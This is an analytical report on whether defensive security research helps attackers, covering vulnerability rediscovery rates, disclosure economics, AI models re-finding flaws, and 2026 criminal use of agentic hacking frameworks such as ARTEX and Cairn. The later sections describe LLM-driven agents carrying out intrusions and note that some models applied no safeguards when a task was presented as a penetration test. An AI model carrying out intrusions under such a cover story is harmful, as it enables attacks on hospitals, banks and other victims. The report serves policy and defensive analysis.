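The pattern holds only where defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that they can do so against missiles. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting. Nine percent of the missiles get through, which is about one from a salvo of ten and nine from a salvo of a hundred. If both sides spend more, more missiles get through. Drone swarms might be different because defending drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible and far from certain.

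*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems against each other. When a defense counted only if the system also kept working, the agents' success at defending and at breaking in did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is evidence against the idea that AI attackers must always win. But the agents had only 15 minutes, too short for longer attacks to finish reliably, and a real intruder may have months.

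### Building the defense first

If the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do, people can try to change the order. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out this idea in his book *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned it into a principle for governments and research funders. They recommend speeding up technologies that reduce risk and, where possible, delaying those that increase it. The technologies to speed up include vaccines and other defenses, safety features built into a risky technology, and safer substitutes for it. This requires foreseeing a technology's effects and changing when it arrives, both of which they find "sometimes viable". A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2024 under a new name, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al.).

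The best example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Powerful quantum computers would break nearly all current encryption, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are working to replace it before such machines exist. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, uses this case in the chapter *Differential Technology Development* to show that the approach can work. Everyone can foresee the threat, and the new encryption counters it directly. The new encryption also gives an attacker nothing to use, so this case is weak evidence about defensive work that starts by building an attack.

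Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularized the idea. In November 2023, according to the d/acc research group, he responded to the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by proposing d/acc, which stands for defensive, decentralized, differential or democratic acceleration. He wants people to accelerate protective technologies without giving central authorities more power. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, reported on its podcast that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a program inspired by d/acc.

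Many of Buterin's examples raise little worry about proliferation. Air filters, ventilation and testing wastewater for viruses all help against a pandemic without showing anyone how to make a virus. He looks for tools that are by nature better at protecting than destroying. Such tools are harder to find in cybersecurity, where an agent that finds flaws can help both defenders and attackers.

Some AI safety researchers objected that d/acc would be too slow if very powerful AI is only a few years away, and that governments would then also have to slow down harmful technology. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) found this the most compelling criticism and answered it with two proposals. The first is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, giving them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available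 computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could stop running unless three international bodies approved their use each week.

Buterin's preference for decentralization conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice. They would let researchers share some knowledge only with other scientists, so somebody has to decide who counts as a scientist. Buterin distrusts such arrangements because central authorities are often a source of risk themselves, and he mentions government-funded experiments on viruses as a possible origin of Covid. Publishing the design of an air filter carries little risk, so the two positions agree there. They disagree about work that could help an attacker, where somebody has to judge whether secretive institutions or anonymous criminals are more dangerous.

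### The trouble with labeling a technology defensive

All of this assumes that people can tell which technologies are defensive, and they have often been wrong. Sandberg recalls that the inventor Hiram Maxim, asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and censors let him publish it. American engineers later had his book translated and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

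Sandberg replies that predictions can be good enough in some cases even if they are unreliable in general. Prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with experiments that make a virus more transmissible, or when the technology improves in small steps. He considers general-purpose technologies the hardest to judge, which is a problem for anyone who wants to speed up defensive AI.

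Corsi and colleagues share this doubt about AI. They think that most of it can serve either side, and that its effect depends on:

- how capable the system is
- who has access to it
- how easily others can modify it
- how its developers release it
- what safeguards it has
- the political and legal setting

Corsi and colleagues use disinformation as their worked example. People can modify an open model to get around its filters, but defenders can also modify it to recognize a new propaganda tactic. Corsi and colleagues still expect offensive uses to be easier to develop, because an attacker can exploit one weakness while a defender has to coordinate protection across many systems. Developers can use the list of factors to see where they have influence, above all over access. But the paper leaves measuring the factors to later research, so two people could apply the list to the same model and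 reach different results.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need agents that can attack on their own, because existing defensive tools are poor at predicting how attacks will happen. By that reasoning, a hacking agent is a defensive technology as long as only defenders have it.

Wrongly labeling a technology as protective is more serious because one funder can act on the label alone. Sandberg counts this as an advantage of speeding up protective technologies. Stopping a dangerous technology requires everyone to abstain, but a single willing funder can get a protective one built even if all the others misjudge it. If the label is wrong, though, that funder can pay for something that helps attackers.

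Lohn thinks it is probably not very useful to ask whether cyber conflict favors offense or defense, because the goal either way is to develop technology and policy that shift the balance further toward defense. Setting the question aside avoids part of the problem, as long as people can tell whether a particular step helps offense or defense.

The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on what its author calls naive defensive acceleration, argues that each pair of opponents has its own balance between offense and defense. In its fictional example, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out one neighbor. A second neighbor has biological weapons that it never dared to use because the disease could spread back across the border, and the walls remove that fear. The author still supports careful defensive work, especially in biology, but suggests that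 the country might have done better to make an ally of the second neighbor.

Even a step that favors defense may not make states safer. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one. In the worst case, deterring an attack takes heavy armament, and any war is large. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. A defensive technology that moves two rivals from a large offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave both worse off, unless further advances in defense followed.

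## Would attackers have found it anyway?

Fixing a software flaw gives attackers little help if they would soon have found it themselves, as Shevlane and Dafoe think they usually would. Researchers have been trying to measure how often this happens since 2004, and their estimates range from almost never to about one flaw in five.

### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, made the argument in 2004 that much of the later work tries to answer. He imagined a well-meaning researcher who is the first person anywhere to find a flaw in a popular program. If she reports it, the maker publishes a fix, attackers read the announcement, and they break into machines that don't yet have the fix. Call that harm Cpub. If she keeps quiet, probably nothing happens. But there is a chance p that attackers find the flaw too. They then use it secretly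 for a while, doing harm Cpriv, until somebody notices and the public attacks follow as well. Reporting the flaw reduces harm only if

p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub.

Rescorla expected Cpriv to be fairly small, because few attackers know about a secret flaw and using it widely would soon attract attention. He cited an estimate that such flaws stay secret for about a month. If Cpriv were half of Cpub, for example, reporting a flaw would do more good than harm only if attackers had more than a two-thirds chance of finding it on their own.

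To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. If searching uses up the supply, finds should become rarer as a program ages, and the speed of the decline shows how likely any given flaw is to be found. He took 1,391 flaws from a public database and dated each one by the release of the earliest version it affected. He found no clear decline in four operating systems. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even when he pooled all the data in a way he knew exaggerated the decline, the estimated half-life of the supply was about two and a half years. If the supply isn't shrinking at all, p is close to zero and reporting a flaw nearly always does harm.

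Even the pooled figures gave little support for reporting. Here Rescorla assumed that attackers would eventually find every flaw, so not reporting one only postpones the harm. People generally prefer harm later to harm now, so economists discount future harm. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by attackers would do at least 12 percent more harm than the report. At 12 percent a year, it would have to do about 52 percent more. He doubted that it would, and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from attacks. He limited the argument to routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw, and said that research on finding flaws automatically might well be worthwhile.

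The argument's weak point is its assumption that flaws are found in random order. Simon (2004) replied on a cryptography mailing list that, to accept this, he would have to believe the flaws he found were uncorrelated with those others were likely to find, and that experience had taught him the opposite. Rescorla conceded that the rate of rediscovery was an open question that had been studied too little.

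Arnold Reinhold, whose message Rescorla quotes in another reply, objected to treating attackers as a single group. He separated show-offs and petty criminals from organized criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, who were probably saving up flaws for later use. This matters for Cpriv because a government that uses a flaw against a few targets may keep it secret for years, and the one-month estimate would then be far too short.

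### Three measurements

A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* provided the first measurement. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit more than one person with reporting the same flaw. For bulletins from 2002 to 2004, Ozment checked, from public reports and by email, whether those people had worked separately. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.69 percent) had two or three independent finders.

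He thought this was an undercount. Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a fix, which left little time for a second report, and it may not have credited every finder. He also argued that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools and because the security-critical part of a program may be small. When someone discovers a new kind of flaw or a new place to look, others follow. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in software for handling images. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment later criticized vulnerability discovery models in general for treating discoveries as independent of one another.

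Ozment also questioned whether the supply of flaws was constant. He traced 39 flaws in one release of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasize security, to the day someone wrote the faulty code. Two of the ten statistical models he tried fitted the data, and both implied that the supply was shrinking. With more data, he still found a decline, but it was slower and started later.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used information from a private research group about 207 exploits it had developed between 2002 and 2016. They believed the collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold. In the median year, outsiders found and made public the flaws behind 5.76 percent of the exploits whose flaws were not already public. The share was 0.87 percent over 90 days and about 40 percent over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average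 before its flaw became known.

A few months later Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined public records for 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7 percent. It was 3.5 percent for OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library), 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. Their first version, announced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), had put the rate at 15 to 20 percent a year. They lowered it after discovering that many duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice.

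The two 2017 studies' estimates differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart's exploits came from specialists looking for flaws they could use in operations, perhaps in places where few others look. Herr and colleagues' records come from popular products whose makers pay rewards for reports, so many people search the same code. Flaws that are easier to find are probably also rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs, told Herr and colleagues that its finders reported 16.9 percent of the most serious flaws more than once, compared with 28.1 percent of flaws one severity level lower.

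Both studies also miss some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could see only flaws that became public, so their count would leave out a rediscovery that a foreign intelligence service kept secret. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived before the fix came out and somebody recorded it. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one.

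More importantly, none of the three studies observed attackers. Herr and colleagues and Ozment measured how often people who report flaws find what other such people have found. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds what a private group holds, but defenders need to know the reverse. The closest thing to direct evidence is the Shadow Brokers leak of an American agency's hacking tools. Herr and colleagues note that someone had found and used one of the leak's five serious flaws, or 20 percent, before the maker patched it. They warn that nobody knows how well the five represent the agency's whole stock.

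A criminal who runs common tools on a popular browser probably resembles the people in Herr and colleagues' data, and a state that looks for obscure flaws probably resembles the group in Ablon and Bogart's. It seems reasonable to assume a higher rediscovery rate for the criminal than for the state, though the evidence for either is indirect.

### When finding a flaw pays

A simple example shows how much these differences matter. The numbers are invented for illustration. Finding and fixing a flaw pays if

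Disclosing a vulnerability reduces expected damage if (chance that attackers find it during its remaining life) × (damage from secret use) > (share of machines unpatched after disclosure) × (damage if attackers hit every machine).

In this calculation, unlike the earlier one, a secret attack does more damage than a public one, because its victims have no fix and don't know they need one. Suppose the software will remain in use for four more years, a secret attack would do damage of 100, and an attack on every machine after disclosure would do damage of 50. If 30 percent of machines are still unpatched when the public attack comes, disclosure leads to damage of 15. At a rediscovery rate of 5 percent a year, the chance that attackers find the flaw within four years is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The fix therefore prevents expected damage of about 19, which is more than the 15 from disclosure,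 so it is worth making.

The unpatched share may be much higher among ordinary organizations. In the survey that Murphy and Stone cite, 68 percent of British businesses had no policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Some of those businesses will have updated quickly anyway, and some with a policy will have ignored it, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many machines are exposed. If all 68 percent were exposed, the loss from disclosure would be 34.

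| Rediscovery per year | Damage the fix prevents | 30% unpatched (cost 15) | 68% unpatched (cost 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| 5% | 19 | Pays | Does not pay |
| 5.8% (Ablon and Bogart) | 21 | Pays | Does not pay |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 42 | Pays | Pays |
| 20% | 59 | Pays | Pays |

The break-even rate is about 4 percent a year if 30 percent of machines are unpatched, and about 10 percent if 68 percent are. Ablon and Bogart's estimate and Herr and colleagues' are both above 4 percent, but only one is above 10 percent. Either estimate therefore supports disclosure for well-run companies, while for poorly run ones the answer depends on which estimate you accept.

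The damage from secret use matters as much as the rate. If that damage were 20 instead of 100, as it might be if Rescorla was right that secrets leak quickly, then at a rate of 5 percent the fix would prevent damage of only about 4, and disclosure would do more harm than good even among careful users. Ablon and Bogart's finding that flaws lasted 6.9 years on average is evidence against quick leaks, at least for flaws held by skilled groups that use them sparingly.

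The example also assumes that the yearly chance of rediscovery stays the same, which may be wrong. In Herr and colleagues' data for Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. This is partly because the records stop when a fix comes out. But some flaws may also be easy to find when many people have just taken up the same technique, and hard to find afterward. A flaw that has gone unnoticed for years could therefore have a lower chance of rediscovery than the average.

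### Do different AI models find the same flaws?

All these rates come from a time when people did most of the searching. If defenders and attackers now use similar AI models, they may find the same flaws much more often.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) describes a test of 24 combinations of model and settings, each run twice over the same code. Together they found 265 confirmed security flaws. Of these, 38 (14.3 percent) were each found by only one model, and the rest by at least two. If a defender finds a flaw with one model, attackers with access to several others have a good chance of finding it too.

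But any single attacker would miss a lot. The best combination found 160 of the 265, and an average run recovered only about 68 to 91 percent of what the same model found in two runs. All the models searched the same code with the same scanning software, so they probably overlapped more than defenders and attackers working separately would. The 86 percent therefore can't go into the table above as a rediscovery rate, but it does suggest that Rescorla's near-zero chance no longer holds where many people scan the same program with AI.

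Attackers may not need the best models. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could re-find 95 flaws in real projects, including OpenSSL. An AI tool made by the researchers' employer, the security company AISLE, had originally found the flaws. The models were given the vulnerable version of the code and told which files to examine, but not what was wrong. Five of the ten were open models that anyone can download. The best model re-found 65 flaws in four passes, and the best open one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, re-found 62. Together, the ten models found 84. Three inexpensive models, making twelve passes in total, found 70 for $66.

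Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that naming the files made the task much easier. Without that help, an attacker would have to scan every file, which would cost more, and then sort through the results. Even with the help, the models reported around four separate problems for every known flaw they re-found. Some of those could also be real flaws, but someone would have to check them.

The results also varied by programming language. The typical model re-found 81 percent of the flaws in JavaScript, a language common in websites, but only 31 percent of those in C, the language of much of the internet's basic infrastructure. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C.

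David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested the harder kind. In May 2026 they selected six flaws in operating systems and video software that had been publicly linked to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model behind Project Glasswing. They gave each of three other models the right files and three attempts at each flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two of the six, and a third while looking for a different one. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, found none. A model that David and Gervais call Claude Opus 4.7 found one, but their methods section lists an older Opus 4 from May 2025, so that result is weak evidence about newer models.

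The test limited each stage of an attempt to 15 minutes, whereas Anthropic had used many parallel workers and repeated searches. Stronger models have also become public since May. The test is therefore better evidence of a delay than of a lasting barrier. For some months, a restricted model could find flaws in C code that people with ordinary access would probably have missed.

Whether a defender gives anything away by announcing a flaw therefore depends on the tool needed to find it as well as on the flaw itself. If a cheap model can find a weakness in a web application, attackers probably would have found it soon, and they learn little from an announcement that comes with a fix. Announcing a flaw that only a restricted model can find gives attackers something they would have had to wait for, and puts the owners of slow-to-patch machines at risk. Keeping quiet forever is not safe either,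 because attackers could find the flaw once they had comparable models. The best time to fix it is before then, and how much harm the announcement does depends on how quickly people install the fix.

### From the fix to a working exploit

Owners have to patch before attackers turn the announcement into an exploit. The private group that Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to get from finding a usable flaw to finishing a working exploit. It finished almost a third of its exploits within a week and 71 percent within a month, although one took 955 days. An organization that reliably patched within two weeks would have been ahead of even this skilled group more than half the time.

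A fix can shorten that work because it shows attackers where to look. In 2004 Rescorla could cite only persistent rumors that attackers took fixes apart to learn what they repaired, but in an interview with Al Alsadi and colleagues, one exploit writer described doing this. Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, so their test overstates how easily attackers find unknown flaws. But the test is informative about fixed flaws, because a fix gives an attacker the same hint, often down to the changed lines. Cheap models can probably identify the flaw behind many fixes, particularly in web applications, though Simecek and colleagues did not ask them to take the further step of writing exploits.

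Murphy and Stone expect AI to bring exploits sooner, leaving organizations that only catch up with today's best practice still too slow. They say many are behind because companies tend to spend on security only after an attack, apparently thinking one unlikely. Until now, with skilled attackers in short supply, that was often a fair guess. If AI makes attacks cheaper, criminals can go after companies that were not worth the trouble before, and disclosure does more damage the more machines are not patched in time. Mosk's main comparison, which covered large firms' products, showed no increase in attacks within a month of Glasswing's disclosures.

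In the example, faster exploits weaken the case for publishing a fix, while more frequent rediscovery strengthens it. Suppose exploits came so quickly that no machine had the fix when the attack arrived, though owners installed it soon afterward. Disclosure would then cause the full 50 in damage, and the break-even rediscovery rate would rise to about 16 percent a year. That is higher than either 2017 study found overall, so at the rates they found, publishing a fix would usually do more harm than silence. If AI pushed rediscovery to 20 percent a year, publishing would still be worthwhile because the fix would prevent damage of 59.

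Automatic updates make the answer depend much less on the rate. If they left only 5 percent of machines unpatched when the attack came, the example's break-even rate would be about 0.6 percent a year, and finding and fixing the flaw would be worthwhile at every measured rate. Rescorla similarly wrote in 2004 that wider automatic patching would make disclosure look more attractive.

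## Do attackers use the tools and exploits that security researchers publish?

A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once owners install the fix. A published attack tool has no equivalent fix, so it stays useful as long as someone can find a badly maintained system to use it on. The harm from publishing a tool therefore depends mostly on who uses it and what they would have used instead.

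### What attackers copied before AI agents

Litvak (2020) complained in *VB2020* that security professionals had argued for years about public hacking tools with very little evidence on either side. Litvak worked for Intezer, a company that compares the code of malware samples, and used its database to find out what attackers had copied.

When a programmer builds an open-source library into a larger program, the program contains the library's machine code, which can vary depending on how the programmer compiles it. Litvak therefore wrote a tool that compiled dozens of offensive libraries into all the code patterns they could produce, and searched for those patterns in Intezer's collection. He used the matches to map which hacking groups had used which public projects. Many of the connections were new, because the libraries sat inside larger tools and investigators had not mentioned them in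 their reports.

Catalin Cimpanu reported more of the study's results for ZDNet in 2020. Litvak looked at 129 tools. Attackers most often reused tools for controlling computers remotely and code that hides one program in another's memory. They seldom used public tools for stealing passwords, apparently because criminals were already selling each other better ones. They also tended to avoid tools that were complicated to use.

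The last two results help show how much difference publication made. Public tools gave little to attackers who already had good ones of their own. When a public tool took skill to use, publishing it did not by itself lead many more attackers to use it, but language models can now supply some of that skill. For the tools that attackers did reuse, the map can't show whether they would otherwise have written their own. It also misses anyone who rewrote the code before using it, and it links groups to tools without counting victims.

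*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used records from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers, to compare attacks on flaws that were secret, public without a fix, or public with a fix. On average, flaws with a fix drew the most attacks. When a maker released a fix for a secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, as one would expect if attackers learned about the flaw from the fix. When the flaw was already public, the fix reduced attacks.

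In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) found a much larger increase. Attacks on the 18 flaws they studied increased by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. They found these flaws by searching dated records of files downloaded by 11 million computers for files that analysts later identified as exploits. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them, about ten times as long as Rescorla had assumed in 2004.

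That figure is easy to misread. Before disclosure, a few groups were probably using each flaw against a few chosen targets, so even a modest wave of attacks afterward would be a huge multiple. The 18 flaws are also unusual because attackers had already found them worth using. Most disclosed flaws, including those in Mosk's data, attract no detected attacks. The announcement, the fix and working exploit code also tend to come out within a short time of each other, so the figure doesn't show which of them caused the jump in attacks.

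Ransbotham and Mitra (2011), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, avoided part of this problem by comparing different ways of publishing. They analyzed security alerts from 960 clients of an American company that monitors other firms' networks. When a finder published a flaw immediately, attacks arrived sooner and reached slightly more of the clients, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower. Researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish immediately, though, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways. Firms that pay for monitoring are also probably better defended than most.

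Attackers clearly read what defenders publish, and publication makes some attacks happen sooner. The older studies provide much weaker evidence on whether it increases the total number of attacks, and they mostly concern security flaws. They also don't cover cases where a tool's makers had tried to control access to it, such as cracked copies of Cobalt Strike and the theft of tools from the security company FireEye.

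### What an agentic offensive framework does

In an ordinary penetration test, software does many of the steps, such as listing the machines on a network or trying a known weakness. A person reads the results and decides what to do next. In an agentic offensive framework, a language model does most of the person's work.

Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes a framework called ARTEX, in which the user names a target and an objective, and a planner agent divides the objective into tasks. Worker agents carry out the tasks with security tools, many of them free and years old. ARTEX records the agents' findings in a shared graph so they can build on each other's work. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) adds that the agents change tactics when something fails and can work around the clock without constant supervision.

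ARTEX contains no language model. The user connects one from an outside provider, such as the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the framework to the body, frame and wheels.

### ARTEX, from release to withdrawal

In July 2026, a developer who goes by Autumn-27 and writes in Chinese published ARTEX on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and said it was for authorized security testing. Within ten weeks, between 1,500 and 2,000 users had starred it, which is roughly like bookmarking it.

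Attackers took only weeks to adopt ARTEX. The FBI dated the first campaigns to August at the latest, according to gHale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*. The targets included manufacturers, banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies around the world. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Others broke into a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, which gave them access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In October, one group used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, according to CrowdStrike.

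Autumn-27 removed the code on October 8 after reports of abuse, before the FBI issued its notice on November 13. *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026) quotes the developer's statement that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer also said that ARTEX would become closed-source and that the public version would get no more updates.

Removing the code did little to stop people from getting it. The FBI listed forks (copies that other programmers develop separately), versions in other languages, archived copies and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO. Cox spoke to several people who were still offering the code to anyone. The translations probably brought in more users, since the original interface was in Chinese.

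Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that in early November the company Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found ARTEX running on 1,465 computers where outsiders could reach it. The FBI put the number of reachable control panels at more than 1,600 and thought the true total was much higher, because scanners can't see installations behind a firewall. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті*, more than 800 of the installations Censys found required no password. Anyone who found one could have launched attacks from it, so careless users of the leaked tool were making it available to still more people.

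These figures count installations, not attacks. Silas Cutler, the Censys researcher who wrote up the finding, said that authorized testers run many of them. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth, which would be about 140 computers, were running alongside other malicious tools. This is uncertain evidence of crime, because penetration testers use many of the same tools as criminals, and a criminal may run ARTEX alone.

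A single count can't show whether the withdrawal slowed the spread, but later figures suggest that use of such tools in general kept growing. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency said in late November that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Shadowserver, another organization that scans the internet, found about 4,200 exposed installations of AI hacking tools at the end of November.

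### CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and PentAGI

ThreatBook, a Chinese security firm, bought the open-source project CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and discontinued the public version two months later because attackers were using it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). By then people had made more than 1,300 forks, and independent ones stayed online. Although it owned the project, ThreatBook could only warn users that the remaining copies might not be safe.

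CyberStrikeAI's project page told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test. But researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found it in attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. After getting in, the attackers used it to go from exploring the network to controlling all of it.

Cairn is a less clear example of attackers using a defensive tool because it was not written specifically for penetration testing. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls it simply an AI agent framework in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Others, including Zorz (2026) in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, have grouped it with the testing tools. Unit 42 traced 25 operations in August and September to Chinese-speaking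 attackers who used Cairn against at least 19 organizations and obtained access or data at 10 of them.

The success rate of about half may be too high, because investigators may not have learned about every target, and failed attempts are the easiest to miss. They also saw only part of Cairn's use. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) describes at least three groups that were using it to steal money and keep long-term access to their victims' systems. Google separately found Cairn in an intrusion into the American aerospace sector.

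There is less evidence about PentAGI. Google and the Swiss, Italian and British cybersecurity agencies have all named it among the frameworks that attackers use. It has a web page where testers can follow what its agents are doing, and Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies that anyone on the internet could reach, though these could belong largely to legitimate testers. These accounts give victim counts for ARTEX and Cairn but not for PentAGI.

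Both makers that tried withdrawal did so too late. Autumn-27 acted within about three months of release and ThreatBook within about two months of its purchase. That is fast for this field, but copying is faster, so a developer has to make the important decision before publishing.

### How much is due to the frameworks?

The frameworks and the models that drive them became popular with attackers at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the attacks. A framework is useless to an attacker without a capable model, while an attacker with only the model has to supply the planning and organization some other way. Since the attacks use both, removing either might have stopped them. It is more useful to ask how easily an attacker could have replaced whichever one was removed.

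A case from before ARTEX's release suggests that a competent attacker could quickly build a substitute for it. In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal, apparently after money, broke into an organization's cloud systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the intruder then built a multi-agent framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for the agents. The agents handled technical problems without an operator and collected thousands of passwords and other credentials. CyberInsider reports that building and launching the operation took less than six hours.

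ARTEX could have given this attacker a head start of hours or days. The largely automated intrusion that Bengio and colleagues describe also happened before ARTEX existed. But the homemade framework had a narrower purpose than ARTEX, because its owner had already broken in and wanted only to scan for credentials and collect them. The owner also knew enough to design it, so the case shows what a capable criminal could do but is poor evidence about the least skilled.

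Frameworks were also available well before the surge. In September 2025, the Israeli security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were claiming to use HexStrike AI, another public framework, against newly disclosed flaws. If publishing a framework were enough to cause a wave of attacks, the wave should have come then. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) instead dates a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

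Models improved a great deal in that year. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Sabin that open models are getting close to the best commercial ones, and that combining them with ARTEX and Cairn is what is hurting organizations. The FBI found that attackers who ran ARTEX mostly connected it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and fairly cheap. The FBI observed no safeguards in these models when a user presented the task as a penetration test. A defensive purpose thus also gave attackers a cover story.

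But ARTEX also appeared just before the rise, and it may have been a better framework than its predecessors. Cisco Talos thinks that ARTEX's open release and the surviving copies "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups. Its investigators are experienced, but they have no comparison group of attackers who had the same models without ARTEX. The NCSC attributes the rise to widely available frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to commercial models without the companies' permission. Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal access to AI models and then using that access to run further attacks.

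Attackers can therefore get a model in several ways, but hardly any could train one, while many could probably write a framework. On this evidence, the models are the more important cause, and the frameworks mainly determined how many people could use them and how soon. More recently, the NCSC itself has emphasized models. Its early December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, attributes the change in risk for every organization to the "unrelenting progress of frontier AI models".

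Cairn supports the same conclusion. If attackers can do this well with a framework not designed specifically for penetration testing, withholding the testing frameworks would have left them with a workable substitute. The Swiss and Italian warnings also covered DeepSeek Harness, software for directing agents from the company behind the DeepSeek models. People who want to restrict penetration-testing tools would have to decide what to do about general agent software, which millions of programmers use for ordinary work.

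Published tools still give attackers some head start. Even groups with the skill to write a framework chose the free one, presumably because it saved them work, as Bejtlich argued about an earlier generation of public tools. CrowdStrike calls the group that attacked more than 200 organizations Vapor Panda, using "Panda" for groups it connects with China, and such a group could very likely have built its own framework.

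### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC's November assessment is less alarming than many of the headlines. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that the tools gave agents "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The agents' speed, low cost and persistence were new. They search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and are cheap to run on many targets at once. Meyers agrees that the AI systems have not invented new types of flaws or exploits, and says that defenders know how to stop what they are seeing.

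Yet the NCSC also says that these frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". The two statements are consistent if the uplift depends on the attacker's skill. An experienced criminal already had access to every tool that the agents use, so the framework lets him get more work done. Someone who could never have operated those tools gains much more. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex intrusions, and Meyers goes further, saying that "now you only need the intent to be successful".

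There is better evidence that published tools help existing attackers than that they enable beginners. Cisco Talos says that ARTEX's users are largely financially motivated criminals and groups with links to China, and neither description suggests beginners. Some users seem less careful. CrowdStrike attributed the attacks on the South Korean financial industry to a Chinese-speaking hacker partly because the hacker had left a directory open to the public. Hundreds of people also put ARTEX on the internet without a password, although some of them were surely testers. But none of the well-described campaigns has been traced to someone who couldn't hack beforehand, which may be because investigators find it easier to identify groups they already know.

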